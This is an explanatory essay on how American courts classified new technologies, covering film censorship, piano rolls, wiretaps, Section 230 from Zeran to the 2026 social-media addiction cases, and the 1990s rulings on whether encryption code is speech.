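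Boards rarely banned a film outright. According to the Zinn Education Project, Virginia's censors reviewed more than 52,000 films between 1922 and 1966. They demanded changes to more than 2,000 (about 4%) and rejected 157 (0.3%), of which 38 later won approval. But these figures leave out what film-makers had already cut because they expected trouble.

The industry came to remove much of this material itself. After a series of Hollywood scandals, the largest studios formed a trade association in 1922 under Will Hays, a former postmaster general, partly to head off more government censorship. In 1927 his office issued a list of eleven forbidden subjects and twenty-five that needed special care, compiled from what state and foreign boards already banned. The forbidden subjects included ridicule of the clergy, scenes of childbirth, and sexual relationships between Black and white people. Compliance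 was voluntary, and the list had little effect.

The Production Code of 1930 had more success once the association began to enforce it in 1934 with a $25,000 fine for any member that released an unapproved film. Hwang attributes this success to changes in the industry. Sound had made it expensive to recut a finished film for each state's censors, so it was cheaper to settle the content before shooting. The big studios had also bought chains of theatres, so they could keep unapproved films off most of the important screens. The ruling contributed to the Code, but so did the studios' fear of Catholic boycotts. This private system of censorship had grown up partly to satisfy government censors, but it could continue without them.

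### How the Court came to reverse itself

In 1925 the Supreme Court began to apply the free-speech guarantee to the states. In 1931 it ruled in a newspaper case, *Near v. Minnesota*, that governments may not normally restrain a publication in advance. State film boards imposed this kind of restraint, so after 1931 their legality depended almost entirely on whether film was classified as commerce or speech. In 1948 the Court also refused to treat entertainment as a lesser kind of expression, because the line between entertaining and informing was too hard to draw.

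Film had changed in the meantime. The American Civil Liberties Union at first accepted that films were only pictures, but changed its view once they had dialogue, and by 1929 it opposed all censorship of talking films. By the 1930s cinemas regularly showed newsreels. The government used films for propaganda in both world wars. By the mid-1940s more than half of Americans went to the cinema every week.

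In *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, a 1948 antitrust case, Justice William Douglas wrote for the Court that it had "no doubt" that films were part of the press the First Amendment protects. This was a dictum, since the case was about monopoly, but it gave lawyers reason to think the Court was ready to reconsider the legal status of films. The ruling also led to the break-up of a system in which five studios controlled about 80% of the leading city theatres, which gave independent distributors better access to theatres. Despite the dictum, the Court declined to hear two censorship cases brought soon afterwards with the help of the industry's association.

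The case the Supreme Court did take came from Joseph Burstyn, an independent importer of foreign films. It concerned Roberto Rossellini's *The Miracle*, a forty-minute film about a young woman who believes Saint Joseph is the father of her child. New York's censors licensed the film in November 1950, and it ran for about eight weeks. After protests, mainly from Catholic groups, the state's education board decided the film was "sacrilegious" and had the licence withdrawn. The industry's association gave Burstyn no help, because its lawyers doubted he would win much and it didn't want to offend the Catholic Church.

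A New York appeals court ruled against Burstyn based on the 1915 decision. When the state's lawyer relied on it before the Supreme Court, Chief Justice Fred Vinson interrupted him to recite the 1948 dictum.

The Court ruled unanimously for Burstyn in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). Justice Tom Clark wrote that films are a significant medium for ideas, and that selling them for profit does not remove their protection, just as it does not for books and newspapers. Any special capacity for harm, which McKenna had feared, might affect how far a state could control films, but it did not put them outside the First Amendment. Courts now need the same distinction between coverage and degree of protection for chatbots.

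Clark also pointed out that the 1915 ruling had interpreted only Ohio's constitution. Mutual had raised the federal claim in the lower court and then dropped it. Lawyers and judges had treated the decision as a First Amendment holding for decades, but the Court had no such holding to overturn, which probably made the reversal easier.

Historians disagree about which change mattered most. Barbas (2012), in *How the Movies Became Speech*, describes the standard view that the growth of free-speech law made the reversal inevitable. She argues that film and the press had also converged. Films had taken on some of the work of newspapers, journalism had borrowed the style of films, and opponents of censorship had used the resemblance in their campaigns. Clark's opinion rests mainly on legal doctrine and mentions the arrival of sound only in a footnote. But doctrine alone doesn't explain why the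 1915 classification lasted 21 years after *Near*. This may be partly because the studios best able to pay for a lawsuit had already adapted to censorship.

### What survived the reversal

The narrow 1952 holding stopped states from banning a film as sacrilegious but left open whether they could censor obscene films under a more precise law. State censorship boards therefore kept operating. Ohio's censors returned to the Court in *Superior Films, Inc. v. Department of Education* (1954) and lost. Wikipedia's *Film censorship in the United States* dates the end of their board to 1955.

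Censors lost six cases in the seven years after *Burstyn*, but in 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to require distributors to submit films before showing them. Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, then challenged censorship by showing an inoffensive film without submitting it. In 1965 the Court ruled for him, without declaring advance approval unconstitutional in itself. A censor now had to license a film quickly or go to court and prove that the Constitution did not protect it, and the law had to provide for a prompt judicial decision. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, every remaining state except Maryland stopped censoring films within two years.

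Maryland rewrote its law to meet the new requirements and kept censoring films until 1981, when the legislature closed its censorship board to save money. According to Maryland 400's *Maryland Board of Censors goes out of business* (2024), the legislature decided that the three-person operation was no longer worth $100,000. The industry's Production Code lasted until 1968, when the film association replaced it with the age ratings it still issues.

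### Piano rolls

A player piano plays notes automatically as air passes through holes in a moving paper roll. By 1902 Americans owned at least 70,000 of them, and manufacturers were cutting a million or more rolls a year, usually without paying composers. A music publisher sued the Apollo Company over rolls of two of its songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe".

In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the Supreme Court held that piano rolls were not copies under the copyright statute. Justice William Day defined a copy of music as a written or printed record "in intelligible notation". Even the people who made the rolls could not read them as music, so he classed them as parts of a machine. He acknowledged that manufacturers were using composers' work without paying for it, but said this was a matter for Congress. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed reluctantly;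 he thought the purpose of copyright called for a broader rule.

Congress acted in March 1909, just over a year later. It was already working on a general revision of copyright law, which experts had urged for years, according to the House Committee on Patents' *The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909). The new Act gave composers a right over mechanical reproductions of their music. Legislators feared that Aeolian, the leading maker of player pianos, would buy up that right and monopolise the trade, so they added a compulsory licence. Once a composer had allowed one recording, anyone else could make another for two cents a copy. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) raises the possibility that Aeolian was behind the lawsuit.

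Composers had in fact waited 21 years for the correction, because a lower federal court first held in 1888 that piano rolls were not copies. Congress also left the definition of a copy unchanged, so the idea that people must be able to read a copy lasted until the Copyright Act of 1976. Compulsory licensing of recorded songs continues today.

### Wiretaps

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches of their "persons, houses, papers, and effects". In the 1920s federal agents without a warrant listened for months to the telephone calls of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle. They attached their equipment to wires in the street and in the basement of an office building, and never entered the suspects' homes or offices. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was not a search, because the agents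 had only listened. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, warning that technology would give governments subtler ways to invade privacy than breaking into a house.

Chief Justice William Howard Taft had written for the majority that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute, and in 1934 Congress partly did so by prohibiting anyone from intercepting a call and disclosing what was said. In 1937 the Court relied on that law to exclude wiretap evidence from federal trials. The Justice Department read the law as banning only disclosure outside the government, and continued to tap calls.

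The constitutional classification stayed in place. In 1942 the Court applied it to a listening device held against an office wall and found no search, but in 1961 it found a search where police had pushed a microphone into a heating duct, so whether the Constitution applied could depend on a few inches. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a telephone booth to record a gambler's calls. The Court held, seven to one, that this was a search, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Congress passed a law on wiretap warrants the next year. The old test still has some force, since the Court ruled in 2012 that physical intrusion on property can by itself count as a search.

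### Why one correction was faster

In all three cases, the judges compared the new technology with an older one and asked whether it shared a familiar outward feature, such as readable notation or entry into a house. They gave little weight to whether it served the same purpose. Part of each original classification also remained after later corrections.

Legislatures could have granted the protection that all three rulings denied. Ohio could have abolished its film board in any year after 1915, and Congress could have banned warrantless wiretaps outright. It therefore matters less than it seems to that *White-Smith* interpreted an ordinary statute, while *Olmstead* interpreted the US Constitution and *Mutual Film* a state one.

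The cases differed more in who wanted the change. Composers and publishers were organised, and their opponents were other businesses. By contrast, legislatures had created the film boards themselves, and wiretaps were useful to the government. People under surveillance usually did not know about it, and those who found out were often criminal defendants, for whom few politicians would campaign. Film distributors and suspects therefore had to wait for the Court. If the Court had instead wrongly given films or telephone calls constitutional protection, no ordinary law could have taken it away.

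## Online platforms as non-publishers: Section 230, from 1996

American law generally does not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. Congress adopted that rule in 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, and a federal appeals court's broad interpretation a year later gave it most of its legal effect. Because the rule is an ordinary statute, Congress could change it at any time, but has made only one major exception, in 2018. Courts have recently narrowed the rule by allowing claims about platform design.

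### Publishers, distributors and carriers

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Traditionally, the liability of those who pass on someone else's words has depended on how much control they have over the content. A newspaper is a publisher because it chooses what it prints, so a person it defames can sue it as if it had written the words itself. A bookshop is a distributor. Nobody expects the owner to have read every book, so a distributor is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that an item was defamatory. A telephone company is a carrier. It must serve everyone and does not choose among calls, so it is generally not liable for what callers say.

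In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York treated an online service as a distributor. CompuServe carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter of media gossip that an outside firm wrote and loaded directly onto CompuServe's computers. The developers of a rival newsletter sued CompuServe over remarks in Rumorville, including one that called their business a "start-up scam". Judge Peter Leisure compared CompuServe to an electronic library and said it had no more chance than a bookshop to examine what it carried. CompuServe had no reason to know of the remarks, so it won without a trial.

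Prodigy, a competing service, marketed itself to families. It had rules on content, software that screened posts for offensive words, and "board leaders" who could delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on its Money Talk board that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage on Long Island, had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued for $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the New York trial judge Stuart Ain held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to control content, although its users posted some 60,000 messages a day and it could not read them all. (The firm's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to fraud, and the film *The Wolf of Wall Street* tells his story.)

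Together, the two rulings left services that moderated worse off than those that did not. A service that deleted some offensive posts risked liability for every post it missed, while one that ignored its message boards counted as a distributor. Ain knew of this objection but thought customers would pay enough for a controlled service to cover the extra risk.

### What Congress wrote

*Stratton Oakmont* was one trial judge's decision that bound no other court, and a higher court might well have corrected it. But the decision alarmed online services, and Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to undo it. The House adopted the amendment 420 to 4 in August 1995, and President Bill Clinton signed the final law in February 1996, less than nine months after Ain's ruling.

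The main clause provides that no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, so a newspaper is still liable for the articles on its website but not for its readers' comments. This definition also matters to whether Section 230 covers generative AI. A second clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. From the start, Section 230 left federal criminal law, intellectual property law and communications privacy law untouched.

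Section 230 does not mention distributors. On a narrow reading, Congress only abolished the penalty for moderating, so Prodigy, like CompuServe, could still be liable for posts it knew about. On a broad reading, a service is not liable even for those posts.

### Zeran v. America Online

In April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL), then a leading online service, for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. It gave the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with it, with instructions to ask for Ken. Zeran ran his business from that number, so he could not easily change it. AOL removed the first post after he complained, but more appeared, and within days he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for removing the messages too slowly and for failing to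 screen for similar ones afterwards, according to *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, a summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

Zeran argued that AOL was a distributor that had received notice. In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* (1997), Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson rejected this argument for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states. He reasoned that defamation law treats everyone who passes on a statement as publishing it, so a distributor is one kind of publisher and Section 230 protects both. He also warned that if notice created liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about and avoid looking for harmful posts, since finding one would give them the knowledge that made them liable. The court applied Section 230 even though, according to the Digital Media Law Project, the messages were posted before it was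 enacted.

Suppose a user falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant owner was convicted of poisoning customers. The claim costs the owner $5,000 a month. After one month she sends the site proof that it is false, but the site leaves the review up for another six months. The user is liable for the whole $35,000. Under the distributor rule, the site owes nothing for the first month, when it had no reason to know the claim was false, but could be liable for the other $30,000. Under *Zeran*, the site owes nothing. The owner can sue only the user, who may be anonymous or have no money.

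Now suppose the review is true and the owner is lying, but the site can't easily tell. If the site earns $2 from the review and would owe $30,000 for wrongly leaving it up, keeping it is profitable only if the chance it is false is below 1 in 15,000, so under the distributor rule the site would probably delete it. This is Wilkinson's strongest argument, although the calculation exaggerates the incentive a little, because readers leave a review site that deletes every bad review.

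Critics think Wilkinson misread the statute. *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* both depended on the difference between a publisher and a distributor, and of those two terms Congress used only "publisher". Justice Clarence Thomas made this argument in 2020 and added that another section of the same Act made it a crime to knowingly display obscene material to children, even if someone else had created it. He thought Congress was unlikely to have punished knowing distribution in that section while protecting it in Section 230 without saying so. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* objects that the court found a broad free-speech purpose in a provision that Congress wrote to encourage screening.

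The last point is only partly right, because the statute declares a policy of keeping the internet free of regulation as well as removing obstacles to blocking software. Defenders of *Zeran* also point out that legal textbooks had long described distributors as "secondary publishers". In 2002 a House committee cited *Zeran* and wrote that the courts had interpreted Section 230 correctly, though a later committee is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1996. The narrow reading better fits the problem Congress was solving, but the statute's wording allows either reading.

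### How the broad reading spread

Other courts were free to choose the narrow reading, because a federal appeals court's rulings bind only the courts in its own region. No federal appeals court did so, although the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, expressed doubts about the broad reading in 2003. The Tenth Circuit relied on *Zeran* in 2000, the Third in 2003 and the First in 2007.

Some judges followed *Zeran* reluctantly. In 1997 the White House aide Sidney Blumenthal sued AOL over a false report by Matt Drudge, a gossip columnist whom AOL paid $3,000 a month and promoted to its subscribers. Judge Paul Friedman wrote in 1998 that he would have agreed with Blumenthal if the question were open, but he accepted *Zeran*'s account of what Congress had decided. A California appeals court rejected *Zeran* and restored distributor liability, but the state's supreme court reversed that decision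 in 2006, nine years after *Zeran*. The supreme court acknowledged that protecting people who knowingly spread defamation had troubling consequences, but said the law was settled until Congress revised it.

In 2009 the Ninth Circuit applied the broad reading to a lawsuit by a woman whose former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo with nude photographs. The court ruled that Yahoo was not liable for negligently leaving the profiles up. She could still sue over a Yahoo employee's promise to remove them, because that claim depended on the promise and not on Yahoo's role as a publisher. In 2018 the California Supreme Court went further and ruled that Yelp did not have to remove reviews that a trial court had found defamatory.

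Wikipedia (2001), Facebook (2004), YouTube (2005) and Twitter (2006) all started under this protection. The claim that such services could not exist without Section 230 is often made, and it is persuasive as an argument against treating them as publishers. Around 2020, users uploaded some 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so checking it all at normal speed would have needed 30,000 people watching at any moment. But a distributor only has to deal with material after a complaint, as American services already do for copyright. Under a 1998 statute, a site generally avoids paying damages for users' infringements if it removes the material after a proper notice.

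Other laws came to depend on Section 230. A 2010 law forbids American courts to enforce foreign defamation judgments against online services if the judgments are inconsistent with Section 230. The United States also put a version of it into its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which took effect in July 2020. Article 19.17 forbids the three governments to treat an online service as the creator of other people's content when deciding liability for harm. Mexico had three years to comply. The clause does not use the word "publisher", and lawyers disagree about whether it allows a service to be held liable after it has been notified of the content. A US agreement with Japan contains a similar clause.

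In 2019 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, tried and failed to have the clause removed from the North American agreement, partly because she feared it might constrain Congress. The legal constraint is weaker than she feared, because American courts would apply a repeal of Section 230 whatever the agreement required, though Mexico or Canada could bring a trade complaint. But the clause gives the industry another argument against change.

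Congress made its one major exception to Section 230 after litigation over Backpage, a classified-advertising site that carried adverts for prostitution. Three women said traffickers had advertised them there when they were minors, and the First Circuit held in 2016 that Section 230 barred their claims. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which lets victims bring federal civil claims over sex trafficking and lets states prosecute it. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 2. The industry had split, with its main trade group eventually supporting a revised version.

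FOSTA's effects give some support to both sides. Craigslist closed its personal adverts before the law was signed, the kind of over-removal that defenders of Section 230 predict. A few days before the signing, federal agents shut down Backpage under criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked. By 2021, prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

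### Europe's conditional protection

The European Union considered the same problem in 2000 and chose a rule closer to the one for distributors. Under its Electronic Commerce Directive, a company that hosts users' content is not liable for illegal material it does not know about. Once it knows about the material, it keeps this protection only if it acts quickly to remove it or block access. Member states may not require hosts to monitor everything. In the restaurant example, a European site that ignored the owner's proof would lose its protection, and national law would decide what it owed.

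European courts can also order platforms to remove content where damages are not available. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that a court could require Facebook to remove a post insulting an Austrian politician, along with identical copies and closely equivalent posts.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the conditional rule and adds duties. Hosts must provide a way to report illegal content and must explain their decisions to the users affected. A sufficiently precise notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could see that the content was illegal without detailed legal study. A host does not lose its protection just because it voluntarily looks for illegal content. The Act therefore avoids penalizing moderation, as *Stratton Oakmont* did, without protecting hosts that ignore notices, as *Zeran* did. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly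 users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including risks to children. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

YouTube and Facebook operate under these rules in Europe, so user-generated content can survive even when platforms can be held liable after notice. The same rule might do more harm in the United States, where lawsuits are expensive, juries can award large damages, and defendants usually pay their own lawyers even if they win. A small American site would therefore have more reason than a European one to delete a post after a doubtful complaint.

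### Claims about design

American courts have narrowed Section 230 mostly by deciding that some claims are not about publishing. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, for a questionnaire that made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The company had written the questions, so it had helped to create any unlawful answers.

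The same court went further in 2021. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photograph. Three young men died in Wisconsin in a car that had reached 123 miles an hour while one of them was using the filter, and two sets of parents argued that the filter encouraged speeding. The court let them sue Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, because Snap could have removed the filter without monitoring or changing anything its users posted.

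Recommendation algorithms are harder to classify, because choosing what to show people is what publishers do. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claims based on the recommendation. The Supreme Court had recently said that a platform's selection and arrangement of posts can be its own expression, protected by the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, not information from someone else. Judge Paul Matey, writing separately, would have restored the distinction between publishers and distributors that *Zeran* had erased.

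The Third Circuit's reasoning would also remove protection from the editorial choices that Section 230 was meant to protect online, because a newspaper's choice of which letters to print is its own expression too. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which decided *Zeran*, reached the opposite result in a suit over claims that Facebook's algorithm radicalised the man who murdered nine worshippers at a church in Charleston.

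The largest test of design claims came from lawsuits over social media addiction. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, the owner of Instagram, and Google, the owner of YouTube, negligent towards a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She said she became addicted to their platforms as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by focusing on features such as autoplay. Huamani reports in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (2026) that the jury awarded $3 million for the harm and $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

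Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June. *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026) reports that she ruled this way because Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and because the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content. Both companies appealed in July.

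Design is difficult to separate from content in these cases. Meta's lawyers told the highest court in Massachusetts that nobody would use Instagram without users' posts, let alone become addicted to it (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta's Legal Shield Meets Pivotal Test in Teen Addiction Case*). That is true, but the same posts might do less harm with weaker prompts to keep watching. A better test is whether the company could meet the duty without reviewing or removing posts. It could easily remind users to stop at midnight without doing either, but to obey an order to recommend fewer videos about dieting, it would have to review videos to find the ones about dieting.

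Courts do not yet agree on where to draw this line. In the parallel federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers treated an endless feed as a publishing decision that Section 230 protects, but allowed claims about weak age checks and parental controls. The Massachusetts court ruled that Section 230 did not bar the state's design claims against Meta. MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reports that the company asked the US Supreme Court to review that decision. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed the same month in a Nevada case, raises the question of the main clause's scope.

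In 2022 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a Section 230 case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos, but it decided the case in 2023 without interpreting the statute. The Court has never endorsed *Zeran*, so it could abandon *Zeran*'s reading of the statute without overruling its own precedent.

### A defence, not an immunity from suit

In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal without deciding which claims Section 230 bars. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss some of the addiction claims, and Meta appealed before trial. It could do so only if Section 230 gave it a right not to face trial. The court held that the statute provides a defence to liability, which an appeals court can consider after trial, and not an immunity from suit.

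Meta relied on a sentence in the statute that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law. The Ninth Circuit read this as a rule about which law prevails, and noted that Congress uses clear language in other statutes when it wants to spare a defendant the trial itself. Meta also pointed out that the court had called Section 230 an "immunity from suit" in several opinions. The judges replied that none of those cases had depended on the phrase, so it was not binding. A loose remark about corporations in 1886 became settled law within a few years, but the Ninth Circuit refused to give its own earlier wording that status.

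Defenders of Section 230 say the Ninth Circuit's ruling removes what made the statute useful. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the statute's real benefit was getting weak cases dismissed early, because the cost of a lawsuit can make a site delete lawful posts even if it would eventually win. He quotes the court's own warning in the Roommates.com case against "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Cope (2026) makes the same point for the EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. Meta can afford to defend itself, but the rule also applies to small services and individual users who host other people's comments.

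This argument is a strong defence of early dismissal but a weaker criticism of the ruling. A trial judge can still dismiss a claim at the outset. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a California federal judge did so in March, in a suit over fraudulent adverts. A trial judge can also permit an early appeal, though Gonzalez Rogers had turned down one such request from Meta. The Ninth Circuit had never held that companies could appeal immediately as of right, and the only other federal appeals court to decide the question, the Tenth Circuit in 2016, had also said they could not. The services most at risk are small ones that lose a borderline motion and cannot pay for a trial, and they will probably settle or delete the post. *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (EPIC, 2026), from a privacy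 group that supported the plaintiffs, treats the decision as a blow to the large companies.

On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states, as Clausen and Fernandez report in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026). The settlement ended a trial in Oakland at which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was expected to testify, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A settlement sets no precedent, so the meaning of Section 230 is unchanged, but Meta agreed to pay even though it had argued that the statute should largely block the claims.

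### Repeal bills

Members of Congress from both parties want to repeal Section 230. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) would repeal it two years after becoming law. Ten senators, five from each party, introduced the bill that December, led by the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrat Dick Durbin. A House bill by the Republican Harriet Hageman would end Section 230 sooner, after 31 December 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 6746*. Both bills went to committee, and neither has become law.

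The two-year delay is partly a bargaining device. In a statement from Senator Graham's office (2025), Durbin said the deadline would force technology companies to negotiate, and that victims could go to court if the companies did not. Repeal alone would not create a new rule to replace Section 230, so judges would have to return to the common law, including *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont*, and decide again whether a service that moderates is a publisher.

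Even some sponsors prefer narrower bills. When the Medill News Service asked Senator Richard Blumenthal about the repeal bill's chances in committee, he said he would like to see a vote on the Kids Online Safety Act, which had more support. The STOP CSAM Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously, would let victims sue platforms that knowingly host child sexual abuse material. It would restore the knowledge-based liability that *Zeran* removed, but only for that material. Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

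## Computer code as speech, from the 1990s encryption cases

In the 1990s, lawsuits over rules that treated encryption software as a weapon led American courts to decide for the first time whether the First Amendment covers computer code. Their rulings led to the slogan "code is speech", which companies and activists have since used to oppose rules on data, phones, 3D-printed guns and AI models. The rulings were narrower than the slogan. The best-known appeals court opinion lost its legal force within five months, and another appeals court upheld a ban on publishing a program. In 2026 the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment doesn't cover code that only performs a function.

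### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so it tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. The State Department put encryption software on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and military radar, so nobody could export it without a licence.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle partly to show that these rules were absurd. The rules restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce a message to a short string from which nobody can practically recover the original. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system from a hash function. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until someone added one.

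In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish the code and an academic paper about it. The department replied that the code was a munition, and in October 1993 it told him that the paper was one too. It reversed its decision on the paper in June 1995, after he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel describes the correspondence in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996).

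### A book and a disk

Programmers mostly write source code, which is text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. People can therefore read source code, and it is also most of what they need to make a working machine.

The government treated the same code differently depending on its form. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption methods. The department said that anyone could export the book. Karn then asked about a disk containing the code from the book, and the department classified it as a munition.

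Judge Charles Richey upheld that decision in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). He assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech, and asked why the government was restricting it. A law that restricts speech because of its content must normally pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law that restricts speech for another reason faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Richey applied intermediate scrutiny because the government was worried about what foreigners could do with the disk, not about any idea on it.

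Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to second-guess the President on foreign policy, and he thought it rational to treat the disk more strictly than the book because using the printed code took more time and effort. That extra effort did not stop volunteers in Europe, who in 1997 scanned the printed source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the software from it.

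### Bernstein's victory and its withdrawal

Less than four weeks after Richey's decision, Patel ruled that Snuffle's source code was speech. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1996), no American court had previously treated source code as speech under the First Amendment. In December she held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. By then President Bill Clinton had moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, whose new rules counted posting code on an open website as an export. Patel struck those rules down as well, and the government appealed.

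The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government offered no evidence against this, but argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that a computer can't use source code until someone compiles it, and that expression doesn't lose its protection because it also has some function. She added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech.

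Fletcher then found that the licensing system had the same kind of faults the Supreme Court had found in Maryland's film censorship in 1965. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the President, and no court could review the result. Since these faults were enough to strike down the rules, Fletcher did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. She stressed that the ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as expressive, writing that much of it "surely is not."

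Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He called source code a tool for building an encryption machine, and pointed out that most people who obtain it want to use it rather than discuss it. Judge Myron Bright, whose vote decided the case, joined Fletcher but acknowledged that Nelson's view had some validity. He suggested that the Supreme Court might take up the question.

On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case with a larger panel, and a two-sentence order by Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew Fletcher's opinion. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed the rules on publicly available source code, and the rehearing never took place.

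The lawsuits probably encouraged the change, but software companies had also lobbied for it for years because foreign rivals could sell strong encryption when they could not.

### Junger and Corley

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that he needed an export licence for four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code, but he might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form.

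A trial judge ruled against Peter Junger, reasoning that encryption code is "inherently functional". The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A program's function matters when a court then applies intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether the government has good enough reasons to regulate the code. Martin sent the case back without applying that test because the export rules had changed since the trial judge's decision.

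The third appeal concerned DeCSS, a program that removed CSS, the encryption system film studios used to protect DVDs. The hacker magazine *2600* posted DeCSS late in 1999. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans trafficking in such tools, and a trial judge ordered the magazine's publisher, Eric Corley, to take the program down and stop linking to other sites that offered it.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that DeCSS was partly speech. It reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that a recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven. Because experienced programmers can read even object code, the court did not limit coverage to source code as Fletcher had. But a recipe has no effect until a person understands it and decides to act, while a program can run after one click by someone who understands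 none of it.

The court therefore treated DeCSS as both speech and function, and held that the statute was aimed only at its function. It compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan on it, since a law against skeleton keys doesn't become a restriction on slogans. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld both parts of the order. Corley could not suggest a narrower way to stop instant worldwide distribution of the program.

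The Second Circuit also distinguished code by its audience. A programmer writing for another programmer is speaking, but one instructing a computer is not. Code addressed to an ordinary user may be speech, depending on whether the user is supposed to think about it. A year earlier, the court had ruled that a program that generated buy and sell signals for currency futures was not speech as sold, because its makers told customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them.

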